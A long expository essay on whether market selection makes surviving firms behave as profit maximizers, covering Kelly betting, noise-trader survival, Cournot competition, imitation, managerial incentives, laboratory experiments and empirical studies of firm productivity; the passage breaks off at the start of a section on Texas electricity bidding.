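Oprea attributes the subjects' high ceilings to a widespread bias toward survival. Risk aversion doesn't explain them. Oprea shows in an online supplement that the high ceilings made earnings more variable as well as lower, because any cash in the account could disappear. An extremely risk-averse subject would have set the ceiling at zero and taken the money immediately.

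The experiment used small sums and people who weren't running real firms. But it suggests that Dutta and Radner's argument doesn't depend on unusual founders, because the habit that makes a firm last seems to come naturally.

### What if the owners are happy for the firm to close?

Dutta and Radner's result gives owners no reason to want their managers to stop maximizing expected profit. The owners of the maximizing firm expect dividends worth 18 instead of 11.6, and they can put the money into other businesses when this one closes.

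Even if maximizing expected profit is good for owners, that doesn't support the selection argument, which is about which firms last. In this model the maximizers disappear, so a firm's long life is evidence that it was not maximizing. Maximization may still be common, but it would have to be because owners want it and can make managers comply.

Selection among owners doesn't favor the highest expected wealth either, so applying the argument to owners' wealth instead has the same problem. The defender might do this because a family that starts one short-lived firm after another may end up richer than a family with one firm that lasts forever.

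### The bet that makes you rich on average

Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any share of their money on a bet that wins with probability 0.6 and pays even odds. Staking everything each time maximizes expected wealth, which then grows by 20% a round, but the first loss leaves the bettor with nothing. The chance of still having any money after 50 rounds is about 1 in 124 billion.

Now suppose the bettor always stakes a share f. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds about 60% of the bets win, so the average growth rate of wealth is

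0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Wealth then grows by about 2% a round. The table shows what happens over 50 rounds to a bettor who starts with 1.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Wealth after 30 wins and 20 losses |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| A fifth | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Half | 117 | 0.18 |
| Everything | 9,100 | 0 |

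Bettors who stake half their money have higher expected wealth than those who stake a fifth, but nearly all of them eventually lose almost everything. Their average is high only because a tiny number get very lucky. *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) works through a similar bet that wins two times in three. Staking everything on that bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.77 million over 50 rounds, while staking a third, which maximizes growth, multiplies wealth by only about 17 in a typical run.

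The physicist John Kelly worked out this rule in 1956 for bets with fixed odds. In a market, the odds depend on how everyone else has bet. In 1992, Blume and Easley showed that selection still favors the investor whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. An investor whose rule always gives the highest rate eventually owns all the wealth.

Suppose it rains on 60% of days. Each day two investors, Ann and Bob, divide their money between bets on "rain" and "dry", then split the whole pool in proportion to what each bet on the correct outcome. Ann puts 60% on rain and Bob puts 80%. A rainy day multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2. Over ten days with six rainy ones, her relative wealth grows by a factor of about 2.8. Ann eventually ends up with nearly all the money because she divides hers according to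 the true chances.

She must also reinvest enough of it. As with the workshop owners, a more patient Bob could overtake her even if she judges the weather correctly. An investor who knows the true chances may also dislike risk enough to divide the money differently. In the 1992 model, this rational investor can lose out to someone whose rule makes no sense as a rational plan.

### Do investors with wrong beliefs disappear?

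The counterpart of Friedman's argument in finance is that investors who forecast better than others should accumulate wealth until their forecasts determine prices. Economists have disputed since the late 1980s whether markets get rid of noise traders, people who trade on mistaken beliefs.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational traders. Noise traders' beliefs change unpredictably, which makes prices risky and discourages rational traders from betting against them. But a higher expected return does not ensure survival, as the table of bets shows, so De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) studied survival directly in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*. In their model, noise traders misjudge how variable returns are and do not affect prices. They concluded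 that such traders can come to hold a high share of total wealth with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and spend more.

Blume thinks this result comes from a mistake about large numbers. In his version of the model, each trader bets on a separate coin. If a group has infinitely many traders, its total wealth follows the average, so a few extremely lucky traders can keep the group rich forever. But a finite group, however large, eventually has no traders lucky enough to do this.

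Suppose a billion people stake everything each round on the bet that wins 60% of the time, and another billion stake a fifth of their money. After 20 rounds, the reckless group has about 95% of all the money, though only about 37,000 of its members have anything left. After 50 rounds, there is a 99% chance that none of them do. So the large-group calculation can be a good guide for a while, depending on the size of the group and how reckless its members are, even though it is wrong about the long run. Blume and Easley raise another objection. Prices in the 1991 model are fixed from outside, so rational traders can't profit from the pricing errors that noise traders would cause if they came to dominate.

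Friedman's side of the debate does best when markets are complete. Sandroni proved in 2000 that if investors are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, only investors with correct beliefs survive. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended this to any complete market in which total output stays within fixed limits. Their reasoning resembles the proof about patient and impatient owners of firms. Let Ann and Bob now choose for themselves how much to save. If they are equally patient, then

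u′(Bob's consumption)/u′(Ann's consumption) = a constant × (the probability Ann gave to everything that has happened)/(the probability Bob gave to it),

where u′ is again the extra satisfaction from one more unit of spending. After 100 days with 60 rainy ones, the ratio of probabilities is about 35,000, and it keeps rising. As with the impatient owner, Bob's consumption must therefore shrink toward zero. This holds whatever their attitudes to risk. Yan found that attitude to risk does matter, but in an economy that keeps growing.

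If patience differs, an investor survives only by having the highest value of

ln β − Σ q ln(q/p),

where β is patience, q is the true probability of each outcome, p is the probability the investor gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Bob's belief in an 80% chance of rain costs him 0.105. Someone who believed in a 62% chance would lose only 0.0008. That investor, with a patience of 0.951, would outlast one with correct beliefs and a patience of 0.95. Even with equal patience, removing small mistakes is slow. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, an investor with correct beliefs would need about 5,400 rounds to go from half of all consumption to 99% against someone who believed in 62%.

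Norman has since built on both theorems. If investors have logarithmic utility and a further condition holds, their shares of consumption follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the frequencies of competing types change in a population.

Selection can also eliminate an investor who learns the truth. If two investors both start with the truth among the possibilities they consider, and both eventually discover it, the one who started with more unknowns to estimate disappears.

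When people can't trade in advance on every outcome, the result can fail. Suppose optimists have bid up the price of the only asset people can save in. An investor with correct beliefs sees that it is a poor investment, so he sensibly spends more now and owns less and less of the economy. Blume and Easley construct cases in which such investors disappear and the optimists remain. Paying for information can have a similar effect. Blume and Easley cite a model by Sciubba in which uninformed traders survive alongside informed traders who must pay for their information.

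Even where mistaken investors do disappear, prices may be wrong in the meantime. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that irrational traders can affect prices significantly without surviving in the long run. In the betting pool, the price of a bet is the wealth-weighted average share of money that investors put on it. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and investors with 99% of the wealth bet accordingly. If the investors with the other 1% put a tenth of their money on it, the price is about twice what it should be, even though their share of the wealth is shrinking by nearly 10% a round.

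## Why selection among rivals can favor behavior that lowers profit

In most of the models so far, one firm's choices affect the others only through slow changes in prices as firms grow. When only a few firms share a market, each firm's output immediately changes what the others earn. A firm can then get ahead by lowering its rivals' profits more than its own. If selection rewards relative performance, as in Alchian's remark that the relatively fastest runner wins the race, it can favor such a firm.

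### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 a unit. The price is 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output. If one firm makes 30 units, the other earns (60 − q)q by making q units, which is highest when q is also 30. So when both make 30, neither can earn more by changing its own output. The price is 40 and each firm earns 900. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, after Augustin Cournot, who analyzed such markets in 1838.

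Now one firm raises its output to 45. The price falls to 25, so the firm makes 15 on each unit and earns 675. Its rival, still producing 30, earns 450. The first firm's profit has fallen by a quarter, but it earns 50% more than its rival.

If the firms make q₁ and q₂, the first firm's lead is

(90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂).

Whatever the rival's output, this lead is largest when q₁ is 45. A profit maximizer stops at 30 because making more would lower the price of everything it sells. But a lower price hurts a rival of the same size just as much, so it doesn't change the lead. A firm that cares only about its lead therefore expands as long as the price is above its cost, as a firm does in a crowded market where its output doesn't affect the price. If both firms behave this way, each makes 45, the price is 10 and neither earns a profit.

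### Why the maximizer may not be the best survivor

Friedman wrote that profit maximization "summarizes appropriately" the conditions for a firm's survival. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this is not generally true when firms have market power, meaning that their own output affects the price. In his model, a firm that departs from profit maximization lowers its own chance of survival, but if it lowers its competitors' chances by more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer called such behavior "spiteful," though a firm can behave this way without intending to harm its competitors.

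When firms have overheads, spite can drive a profit maximizer out of the market. Suppose each of the two firms also pays 550 a year in rent. When both make 30 units, each has 350 left. When one makes 45, it has 125 left and its rival loses 100. The rival's most profitable response is to cut its output to 22.5, but it still loses about 44 a year. If the first firm keeps this up, the rival eventually closes. The survivor then has the market to itself, and 45 is also the most profitable output for a monopolist. It sells at 55 and has 1,475 left after paying the rent.

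This is more damaging to Friedman's argument than a slow takeover, because the rival responded as well as it could and still closed. Winter worried that the ranking of rules might change as firms grow, but here ranking them by profit is misleading even at the start, because the winning behavior earns less than maximization would.

### Copying the most successful firm

Selection can also work through imitation, which Alchian thought was common. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, worked out what happens when a fixed number of firms with the same costs sell the same good and imitate one another. When a firm can change its output, it copies the output that earned the most in the previous period. Occasionally, a firm instead tries an output chosen at random. The table shows one possible history of the two firms, without overheads.

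| Outputs | Price | Profits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 | One firm tries 40 |
| 40 and 30 | 30 | 800 and 600 | The other copies 40 |
| 40 and 40 | 20 | 400 and 400 | One firm tries 45 |
| 45 and 40 | 15 | 225 and 200 | The other copies 45 |
| 45 and 45 | 10 | 0 and 0 | Further experiments fail |

Each step lowers both firms' profits, but the firm that produces more earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. The process stops at 45. A firm that tries 50 loses 250 while the other loses 225. A firm that tries 40 earns 200 instead of nothing, but the other firm earns 225, so the first firm goes back to 45.

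Vega-Redondo proved that if experiments are rare enough, the firms spend almost all of their time at this point, where price equals cost. The "Walrasian" output, named after the economist Léon Walras, is the one that maximizes profit when firms take the price as given. Imitation leads two firms to the output of perfect competition, although neither would choose it if it understood how its own output affects the price.

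Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other situations, such as the use of a shared resource. In a fishery, for example, a boat that catches more fish than the others earns more, and the crews who copy it deplete the stock.

The conclusion depends heavily on the firms having identical costs. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) showed that with the slightest difference in costs, the firms spend some of their time at every outcome in which they all produce the same quantity. Suppose one firm's unit cost is 9 instead of 10, and both firms produce 30 units. If the low-cost firm cuts its output to 29.5, it earns about 929 and its rival earns 915. The rival attributes the higher profit to lower output rather than lower costs, and copies the cut. Output can then drift down as easily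 as up.

Another weakness of the model is that firms cannot close. If each firm paid rent of 550 a year, each would lose 550 at the competitive output. One would eventually have to leave, and the price would rise from 10 to 55.

### How the number of firms matters

The difference between maximizing profit and maximizing the lead over rivals shrinks as the number of firms grows. The table uses the same demand and cost, again without overheads.

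| Firms | Output of each, maximizing profit | Price | Output of each, maximizing the lead over rivals | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| 29 | 3 | 13 | 3.1 | 10 |

With 29 firms, an economist who assumed profit maximization would predict each firm's output almost exactly. In the wheat market, the distinction hardly matters.

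Selection favors spite only when firms compete for survival, customers or imitators mainly with the rivals they hurt. A national market with three firms meets this condition, but a trade with a few shops in each of many towns may not. Suppose a hundred towns each have two workshops. In one town, an aggressive owner earns 675 and the neighbor earns 450, while each owner in the other 99 towns earns 900. If people copy the most profitable workshop in the country, or investors pay for branches of it, they will pick one that produces 30 units and earns 900.

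Anufriev and Kopanyi (2018) studied a market where firms can either take the price as given or allow for their own effect on it. Price takers always earn more than the other firms, but every firm's profit falls as the number of price takers rises. If firms instead consider how switching would affect their own profits, the only equilibrium is the Cournot one. A firm can earn less than a price taker and still lower its own profit by becoming one.

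### Committing to a goal other than profit

Making 45 units lowered the aggressive firm's profit because its rival kept making 30. If the rival expects 45 and cuts its output to 22.5, the price is 32.5 and the aggressive firm earns 1,012.5, more than the 900 it started with. But the aggressive firm needs some way to commit itself to making 45, because the rival has reason to doubt that it will. Once the rival has cut its output, the aggressive firm would earn more by cutting its own output to about 34.

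Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, considered owners who commit by hiring managers. Two owners, who care only about profit, simultaneously decide how to pay their managers. Each owner puts a weight α on profit and 1 − α on sales revenue. The managers then learn each other's contracts and the state of demand, and choose how much to produce. If a unit costs 10, a manager's objective is

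α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue = revenue − 10α × output,

so the manager behaves as if a unit cost 10α. Lowering α makes the manager more aggressive, and the rival's manager, knowing this, produces less.

If one owner does this and the other tells the manager to maximize profit, the first owner's best choice of α is −1.25. The first firm then makes 45 units and the second 22.5. When both owners choose α strategically, each sets it at −0.8. Each firm then makes 36 units, the price is 28 and each earns 648. Both owners would earn more if both rewarded only profit, but an owner who did so alone would earn 576.

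A negative α penalizes managers for making profits, and no real firm is likely to pay its managers that way. It arises here because the unit cost is so low compared with what buyers will pay. At a unit cost of 50, α would be 0.8, so managers' bonuses would depend mostly on profit and partly on sales.

The effect reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Each owner then wants a manager who charges more, because the rival will respond by charging more too. Owners therefore penalize sales, and both firms earn more than they would with profit-maximizing managers. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same two results, finding that outcomes are close to perfect competition when firms compete on quantity and close to collusion when they compete on price. So departing from profit maximization can help or hurt customers,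 depending on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd also found that α approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. A monopolist also sets α at 1, because it has no rival to influence.

Their argument requires each manager to know how the other firm pays. Bloomfield found that pay based on revenue is more common where a commitment to compete aggressively would be more valuable, but only when firms credibly disclose their pay packages. Rivals also seem to adjust their production to disclosed contracts but not to undisclosed ones. This is fairly specific support for the theory, because if directors simply liked large firms, their use of revenue-based pay wouldn't depend on disclosure. But *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) estimated the weights that firms put on profits and sales, and the estimates did not confirm the predictions of a similar model.

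In these models owners choose the distortion, but selection can also produce one that nobody chose. Suppose a unit costs 10. Some managers know this, while others are overconfident and believe it costs 1. Managers meet in random pairs, recognize each other's type and respond accordingly. The table shows what each manager's firm actually earns.

| Manager | Against an accurate rival | Against an overconfident rival |
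|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 900 | 729 |
| Overconfident | 972 | 792 |

A firm with an overconfident manager earns more than one with an accurate manager, whichever type of manager its rival has. Firms with overconfident managers therefore spread, even if selection compares the profits of every firm in the country. Eventually all managers are overconfident and firms earn 792 each, less than the 900 each earned when all managers were accurate. Spite loses its advantage when selection compares firms across separate towns, but overconfidence keeps its advantage because it raises the firm's own profit by making its rival back down.

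Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* (2007) that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion in a player's preferences, some amount of distortion benefits the player because it changes how opponents play. No selection process that favors higher payoffs will therefore eliminate the distortion, and the population doesn't converge to payoff maximization. A companion article, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), applies the approach to overconfidence and to people who care about what others get.

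The theorem doesn't imply that the distortions are large, and it requires that rivals can recognize them. If the accurate rival can't tell that it faces an overconfident manager and keeps producing 30, the overconfident manager's firm produces 34.5 and earns about 880, less than 900. Heifetz and colleagues also show that maximization need not win when players observe each other's goals imperfectly.

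### What an economist can still predict

These results mostly weaken the maximizer claim, that surviving firms behave as profit maximizers would. They don't affect the survival claim, since even firms that make 45 units each break even. The equilibrium claim holds up in Vega-Redondo's model, where price ends up equal to cost, even though this happens because firms fail to maximize profit. When owners commit their managers to high prices, the market moves further from competitive equilibrium.

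Alchian's claim about prediction also holds in these examples. If a tax raises the unit cost from 10 to 20, the price rises from 40 to about 47 with two profit maximizers, from 28 to 36 with sales-rewarded managers, and from 10 to 20 with imitators once they have adjusted. An economist can predict that the price will rise without knowing the firms' goals, but would need to know them to predict by how much.

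### Do people copy their way to competition?

Huck, Normann and Oechssler published an experiment in 1999 on how competing sellers choose output. Their 1997 working paper, *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, describes 120 participants, mostly students, divided into markets of four sellers. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Total output would be 49.5 under a cartel, 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium and 99 under perfect competition. Each market ran for 40 periods, and in each period a seller had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change output. The experimenters paid participants according to their profits and varied what the participants knew.

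| What sellers knew | Average total output, periods 6 to 40 |
|---|---|
| Demand and costs, and rivals' combined output | 84 |
| Demand and costs, and each rival's output and profit | 91 |
| Only the profit from their own output | 102 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and that conditions were stable and the same for all | 105 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and nothing about the market | 147 |

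The top two rows give the cleanest comparison. Seeing each rival's results raised output from about a quarter of the way between the Cournot and perfectly competitive levels to more than half. The difference is statistically significant, though each figure comes from only six markets. Sellers in both groups also had a calculator that could show their most profitable response to any output by the others, so those who copied a rival did so despite having a better guide to profit.

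The bottom row is harder to interpret because those sellers lost money in almost every period, and the experimenters suspected that some didn't understand the situation. Sellers who knew that conditions were stable and symmetric did much better, and their output averaged 96 over the last 20 periods, close to the competitive 99. The figure omits one market that the experimenters excluded as an outlier.

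Few participants were pure imitators. When sellers had full information, 16 of 24 moved at least partly toward the most profitable response, while 6 moved toward the output of the most successful seller. Many also moved toward the average. A minority of imitators was apparently enough to make the market more competitive, because their extra output lowered the price for everyone. In a further experiment, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) again found that quantity-setting markets were significantly more competitive when sellers could see their rivals' actions and profits. This seems to count against a common policy. Regulators often let trade associations publish only industry totals because they fear that detailed figures help firms collude.

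Cost differences undermine Vega-Redondo's theorem, but they don't seem to matter in the laboratory. Apesteguia and colleagues found that the competitive outcome still predicted behavior well.

Forty periods may be too short, however. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets of two and three sellers for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Sellers saw only the outputs and profits of everyone in their market. Within 50 periods, they had pushed the price close to cost, as models of imitation predict. After about 100 periods they began to cut output, and they kept cutting below the Cournot level toward the output a cartel would choose.

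One explanation is that firms may remember more than the last period. A firm that looks only at the last period sees that whoever produced more earned more, but a firm that looks further back can see that all the firms earned more before the others copied the increase in output. In theoretical models, firms that imitate each other but remember enough can end up producing the cartel output instead of the competitive one.

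The long experiment used only two or three sellers, and collusion is harder with more. In the earlier experiment with four, individual sellers sometimes cut their output to near the cartel level, but the others exploited them until they gave up. So small markets may not stay competitive, even if imitation makes them competitive at first. If real firms reconsidered their output once a month, 100 periods would take about eight years.

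## What data on firms show about selection and maximization

The sellers in these laboratory markets never had to close, and the experimenters assigned them their costs. To learn whether selection works among real firms, economists have used factory censuses, company accounts, and records of prices and bids. With these data they can test whether markets move customers and workers toward better firms, and whether the firms that survive maximize profit. Evidence that customers and workers move toward better firms doesn't imply that the survivors maximize profit, because a market can favor the better of two firms when neither is close to the best possible.

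### How much firms in the same industry differ

If competition removed wasteful firms quickly, plants making the same thing would have similar productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs combined. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reviews research showing that they differ widely. In the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios above five to one in China and India.

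Because these figures measure output by revenue, they are hard to reconcile with a market where every plant just breaks even. Suppose two plants each spend 100 on inputs, and the one at the 10th percentile takes in 100. The plant at the 90th percentile then takes in 192 and makes a profit of 92. If the better plant only breaks even, the worse one loses 48 and won't last long. So either the best plants make large profits that rivals fail to compete away, or the plants differ in ways the figures don't measure. Syverson warns that measured productivity is whatever part of output the measured inputs don't explain. If one plant has more skilled workers and the census records only the number of workers, their skill shows up as productivity.

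Firms can differ in productivity even if they all maximize profit, and many economists now use models in which each firm does so with whatever technology it has. Productivity gaps therefore don't refute profit maximization, but they are evidence against the idea, as in Winter's 1971 theorem, that competition leaves an industry using the best method available.

Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, compared American manufacturing industries and found that productivity varies less between plants, and the median plant is more productive, where buyers can more easily substitute one plant's product for another's. This fits Blume and Easley's result that selection can remove a wasteful firm only if rivals can make the same good.

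Selection also takes time, during which a plant's productivity lead fades. Researchers who predict a plant's productivity from its productivity a year earlier typically get a coefficient between 0.6 and 0.8, so on average a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its lead each year. Even at 80%, a plant that starts 1.92 times as productive as another is 1.24 times as productive after five years and 1.07 times after ten.

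Suppose a group of plants with 1% of a market starts out growing ten points a year faster than the rest, and this advantage shrinks by a fifth each year as its productivity lead fades. Its extra growth is 10 points, then 8, then 6.4 and so on, for a total of 50 points. Its market share levels off at about 1.6%, whereas a permanent ten-point advantage would have taken it to half the market in 46 years. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because some differences between plants may be permanent and errors in measuring a single year's productivity make leads look shorter than they are. But it suggests that Winter's condition about persistence matters as much in practice as in theory.

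### Which plants survive

More productive plants are more likely to stay open. Syverson describes this finding as virtually the same across countries, periods and industries, and it is probably the best evidence that market selection exists. It is less clear what the finding shows about efficiency, because most censuses record a plant's revenue rather than its physical output.

Suppose two workshops each spend 500 a week. One makes ten tables and sells them for 100 each. The other makes eight but can charge 130 because its shop is on the main square. The second takes in 1,040 a week and the first 1,000, so a researcher who sees only revenue will think the second is more productive. Selection also favors the second, because it makes 40 more in profit, even though it produces fewer tables from the same inputs.

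Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying American plants for which they had both prices and quantities. The plants made simple, nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice. Plants that produced more from their inputs tended to charge less, so their revenue reflected only part of their advantage. Earlier studies had therefore understated how much efficiency helps a plant survive. They had also understated the benefit of having customers who are willing to pay more, which affected survival more than efficiency did.

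So selection acts on profitability, which depends on efficiency and many other things. This is consistent with Alchian and Friedman, who both wrote about profit. But a firm's survival does not show that its methods are good, because a workshop on the main square may have lasted thanks to its location. Foster and colleagues also found that new plants charge less than established ones. Revenue figures therefore make new plants look less efficient than they are and understate how much entry raises an industry's productivity, which favors the defenders of selection.

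### Whether the better firms grow

Selection also works by making better firms larger. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested this with 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly for the years 2000 to 2007. They left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and their American firms were all publicly listed.

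They first split each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms improving and the part that came from more productive firms gaining a larger share of the workers. Suppose two workshops each employ half of an industry's workers. One makes 4 tables per worker and the other makes 2, so the average is 3. A year later they make 4.2 and 2.1, and the more productive workshop employs 52% of the workers. The average has risen by about 0.19, of which 0.15 comes from the workshops improving and 0.04 from workers shifting to the more productive one.

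| Country | Firms | Share of productivity growth from shifts between firms, median industry | Share of differences in sales growth that productivity explains, median industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

The negative figure for Germany means that workers moved slightly toward less productive firms. Dosi and colleagues had expected selection to be stronger in the more market-oriented British and American economies, but found no sign of this. Selection also wasn't consistently strong in the same industries across countries. In textiles, for example, shifts between firms made up 57% of productivity growth in France but had a negative effect in the other three countries.

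The method Dosi and colleagues use leaves out firms that open and close, because the data don't show whether a firm closed or just stopped reporting. This is a large omission, since about half of new firms close within five years. According to Syverson, research that includes entry and exit finds a substantial role for the movement of business toward more productive plants. The results of Dosi and colleagues are therefore evidence about how established firms grow and shrink, not about selection as a whole.

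The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which Dosi and colleagues related each firm's sales growth to its labor productivity in the same year and the year before. In a typical industry, holding the other year's productivity fixed, a firm that was 10% more productive this year grew about two percentage points faster, while one that was 10% more productive last year grew about two points slower. The two effects roughly cancel for a firm with a steady lead, so firms grew faster when their productivity rose, but staying more productive than others added little to their growth.

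Explanatory power as weak as 14% to 19% is compatible with selection that works in the long run. Suppose half of an industry's firms grow two percentage points a year faster than the rest, and each firm's growth also varies at random with a standard deviation of 20 points, about the figure for France. The difference between the two groups then explains only a quarter of one percent of the variation in growth. But if each group starts with half the market, the faster one has 88% after a century, because the random variation averages out over many firms.

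The near-zero effect of a steady lead is more damaging because the selection argument relies on steady leads to change market shares. It is also a problem for both Nelson and Winter's models and the standard models in which every firm maximizes, since both predict that more productive firms grow faster. Dosi and colleagues think their estimates are, if anything, too high, because things they couldn't measure, such as research spending, probably raise both productivity and growth. But errors in measuring productivity would push the estimates down, and seven years is a short time for market shares to respond.

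In *Growth and survival of the `fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed a representative sample of new American firms and found that growth went mainly to the more productive ones, while profitability played a negligible role. In Friedman's account and in Blume and Easley's model of retained earnings, profits pay for growth. But a young firm can borrow or sell shares to grow before it makes any money, which may explain why profits mattered so little.

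### A shift in American retailing, and a weaker response since 2000

Selection has changed some industries. Single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007, according to the 2018 working paper version of a study by Decker and colleagues. Nearly all of the change came from the growth of large national chains. The chains' stores are about 35% more productive than the single shops, and far fewer of them open or close in a given year.

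Even so, the change was slow. Going from half the market to two-thirds in 30 years means growing about 2.3 percentage points a year faster than the single shops. At that rate, going from 1% of a market to 99% would take about 400 years, even with an efficiency advantage much larger than the 5% advantage in running costs considered earlier.

Decker and colleagues measured how American firms' response to productivity has weakened, using about two million yearly observations of manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. They then checked the results against data on firms in the whole private nonfarm economy. Productivity differences within industries have widened, which would have moved more jobs between firms if the response had held up, but fewer jobs now move. Among young high-tech firms, the response after 2000 was about two-thirds of its peak in the 1990s, and about half in high-tech manufacturing.

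The working paper estimated that by 2010 this was reducing productivity growth in high-tech manufacturing by up to two percentage points a year. The more cautious version published in 2020 describes the evidence of a drag on productivity as "suggestive". Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also objected that the period after 2000 includes the severe recession of 2008 and 2009, while the earlier period has nothing comparable. The recession makes the size of the decline uncertain, but it can't explain all of it, since the movement of jobs between firms in the information sector had already fallen sharply by the mid-2000s.

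Decker and colleagues attribute the change to rising costs of adjustment, such as the cost of hiring and dismissing staff. Whatever the cause, the speed of selection varies over time, so an argument based on American firms' behavior in the 1990s would overstate how fast selection worked ten years later.

### When banks keep weak firms open

Friedman allowed that a firm that didn't maximize returns could survive on outside money. Such money can make a large difference, as it did in Japan in the 1990s. *Does Natural Selection Mechanism Still Work in Severe Recessions?* (Nishimura, Nakajima and Kiyota 2003; journal version 2005) used a government survey to follow Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998. It found that efficient firms closed during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997 while inefficient ones stayed open. This happened mainly among new firms and contributed substantially to a fall in Japan's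 productivity after 1996.

Okada and Horioka (2007), in *A Comment on Nishimura, Nakajima, and Kiyota*, replied that natural selection was still working. They blamed the banks' "forbearance lending," in which a bank lends more to a borrower that can't repay, often to avoid admitting the loss. In their interpretation, the most efficient firms survived on their merits and the least efficient survived on these loans, while those in between closed.

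The reply may well be right about the banks, but it doesn't help the selection argument. Selection in biology can favor both extremes without malfunctioning, but economists who appeal to selection need it to favor efficient firms. If it favors whichever firms owe their banks too much to fail, it is still selection, but we can't infer from it that survivors behave like profit maximizers.

Survival may be a poor measure of a firm's success. One reader of Klein's (2007) blog post *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, which discussed the two papers, pointed out that a firm may close because its assets are worth more elsewhere. When the furniture trade weakens, the owner of a well-run workshop might sell the building for apartments, while a worse workshop on a worthless site stays open. Klein agreed. The reader also noted that counting survivors treats a firm that has grown a hundredfold the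 same as one that is barely open. Another reader thought four years was too short to judge, since banks can't finance inefficient firms forever. That is probably true, but Japan still lost productivity in the meantime.

### One price in every store

Even a firm that has outlasted its rivals may be far from maximum profit. To test whether it maximizes, a researcher has to know its costs and its customers' demand well enough to work out which choices would have earned the most. Supermarkets are good subjects because their checkout scanners record every price and sale.

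DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, studied scanner data from 73 American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains with more than 22,000 stores. They estimated how strongly shoppers at each store react to prices and compared actual prices with the most profitable ones. Their benchmark uses the formula (P − MC)/P = 1/e, so this is close to the test that Mongin wished Heflebower had tried. Most chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though the stores are in both rich and poor neighborhoods and some have many more competitors nearby than others. The median chain earns about $16 million a year less than it would if it charged the most profitable prices at each store.

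Suppose a chain pays 1 for a jar of coffee. A 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2% in one store and by 3% in another. By the formula, the best price is 2.00 in the first store and 1.50 in the second. If each store would make a profit of 100 at its own best price, the best single price for both is about 1.67, and the chain makes about 193 instead of 200.

The profit loss is only 3.4%, but the price is about 17% too low in one store and 11% too high in the other. Shoppers in poorer neighborhoods tend to react more strongly to prices, so uniform pricing probably makes them pay more, relative to richer shoppers, than they would if chains maximized profit. Uniform pricing also means that prices in a town hardly fall when its economy does badly.

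The chains do better at setting their overall price level. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains are broadly consistent with profit maximization. A chain with mostly price-sensitive customers charges less in all its stores.

Winter's condition about variety may explain this pattern. Chains differ in their overall price levels, so customers and investors can reward those that choose the right level. But if nearly every chain charges one price in all its stores, selection has few if any rivals with flexible prices to favor. People in the industry often explained uniform pricing by managers' inertia or concern for the brand's image. Competition among chains that all share these traits would be unlikely to eliminate them.

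Retailers make another mistake, which concern for a brand's image can't explain. Shoppers pay too much attention to the first digit of a price, which is why so many prices end in 99 cents. *More than a Penny's Worth* (Strulov-Shlain, 2023) measures this effect with data on 3,500 products at 25 American chains. Shoppers respond to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were a rise of more than 20 cents. Retailers know about the effect but set prices as if it were much weaker, and lose between 1% and 4% of their gross profit. Every chain uses prices ending in 99, but the most profitable way of using them has apparently not spread.

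### Bidding for electricity in Texas

In the Texas electricity market, firms bid every hour to supply extra power. Each submits a schedule of how much it will sell at each price, and the market operator sets the price at which supply meets demand. Researchers can see the bids and have good estimates of what each power plant costs to run, so they can calculate the bids that would have earned the most profit.

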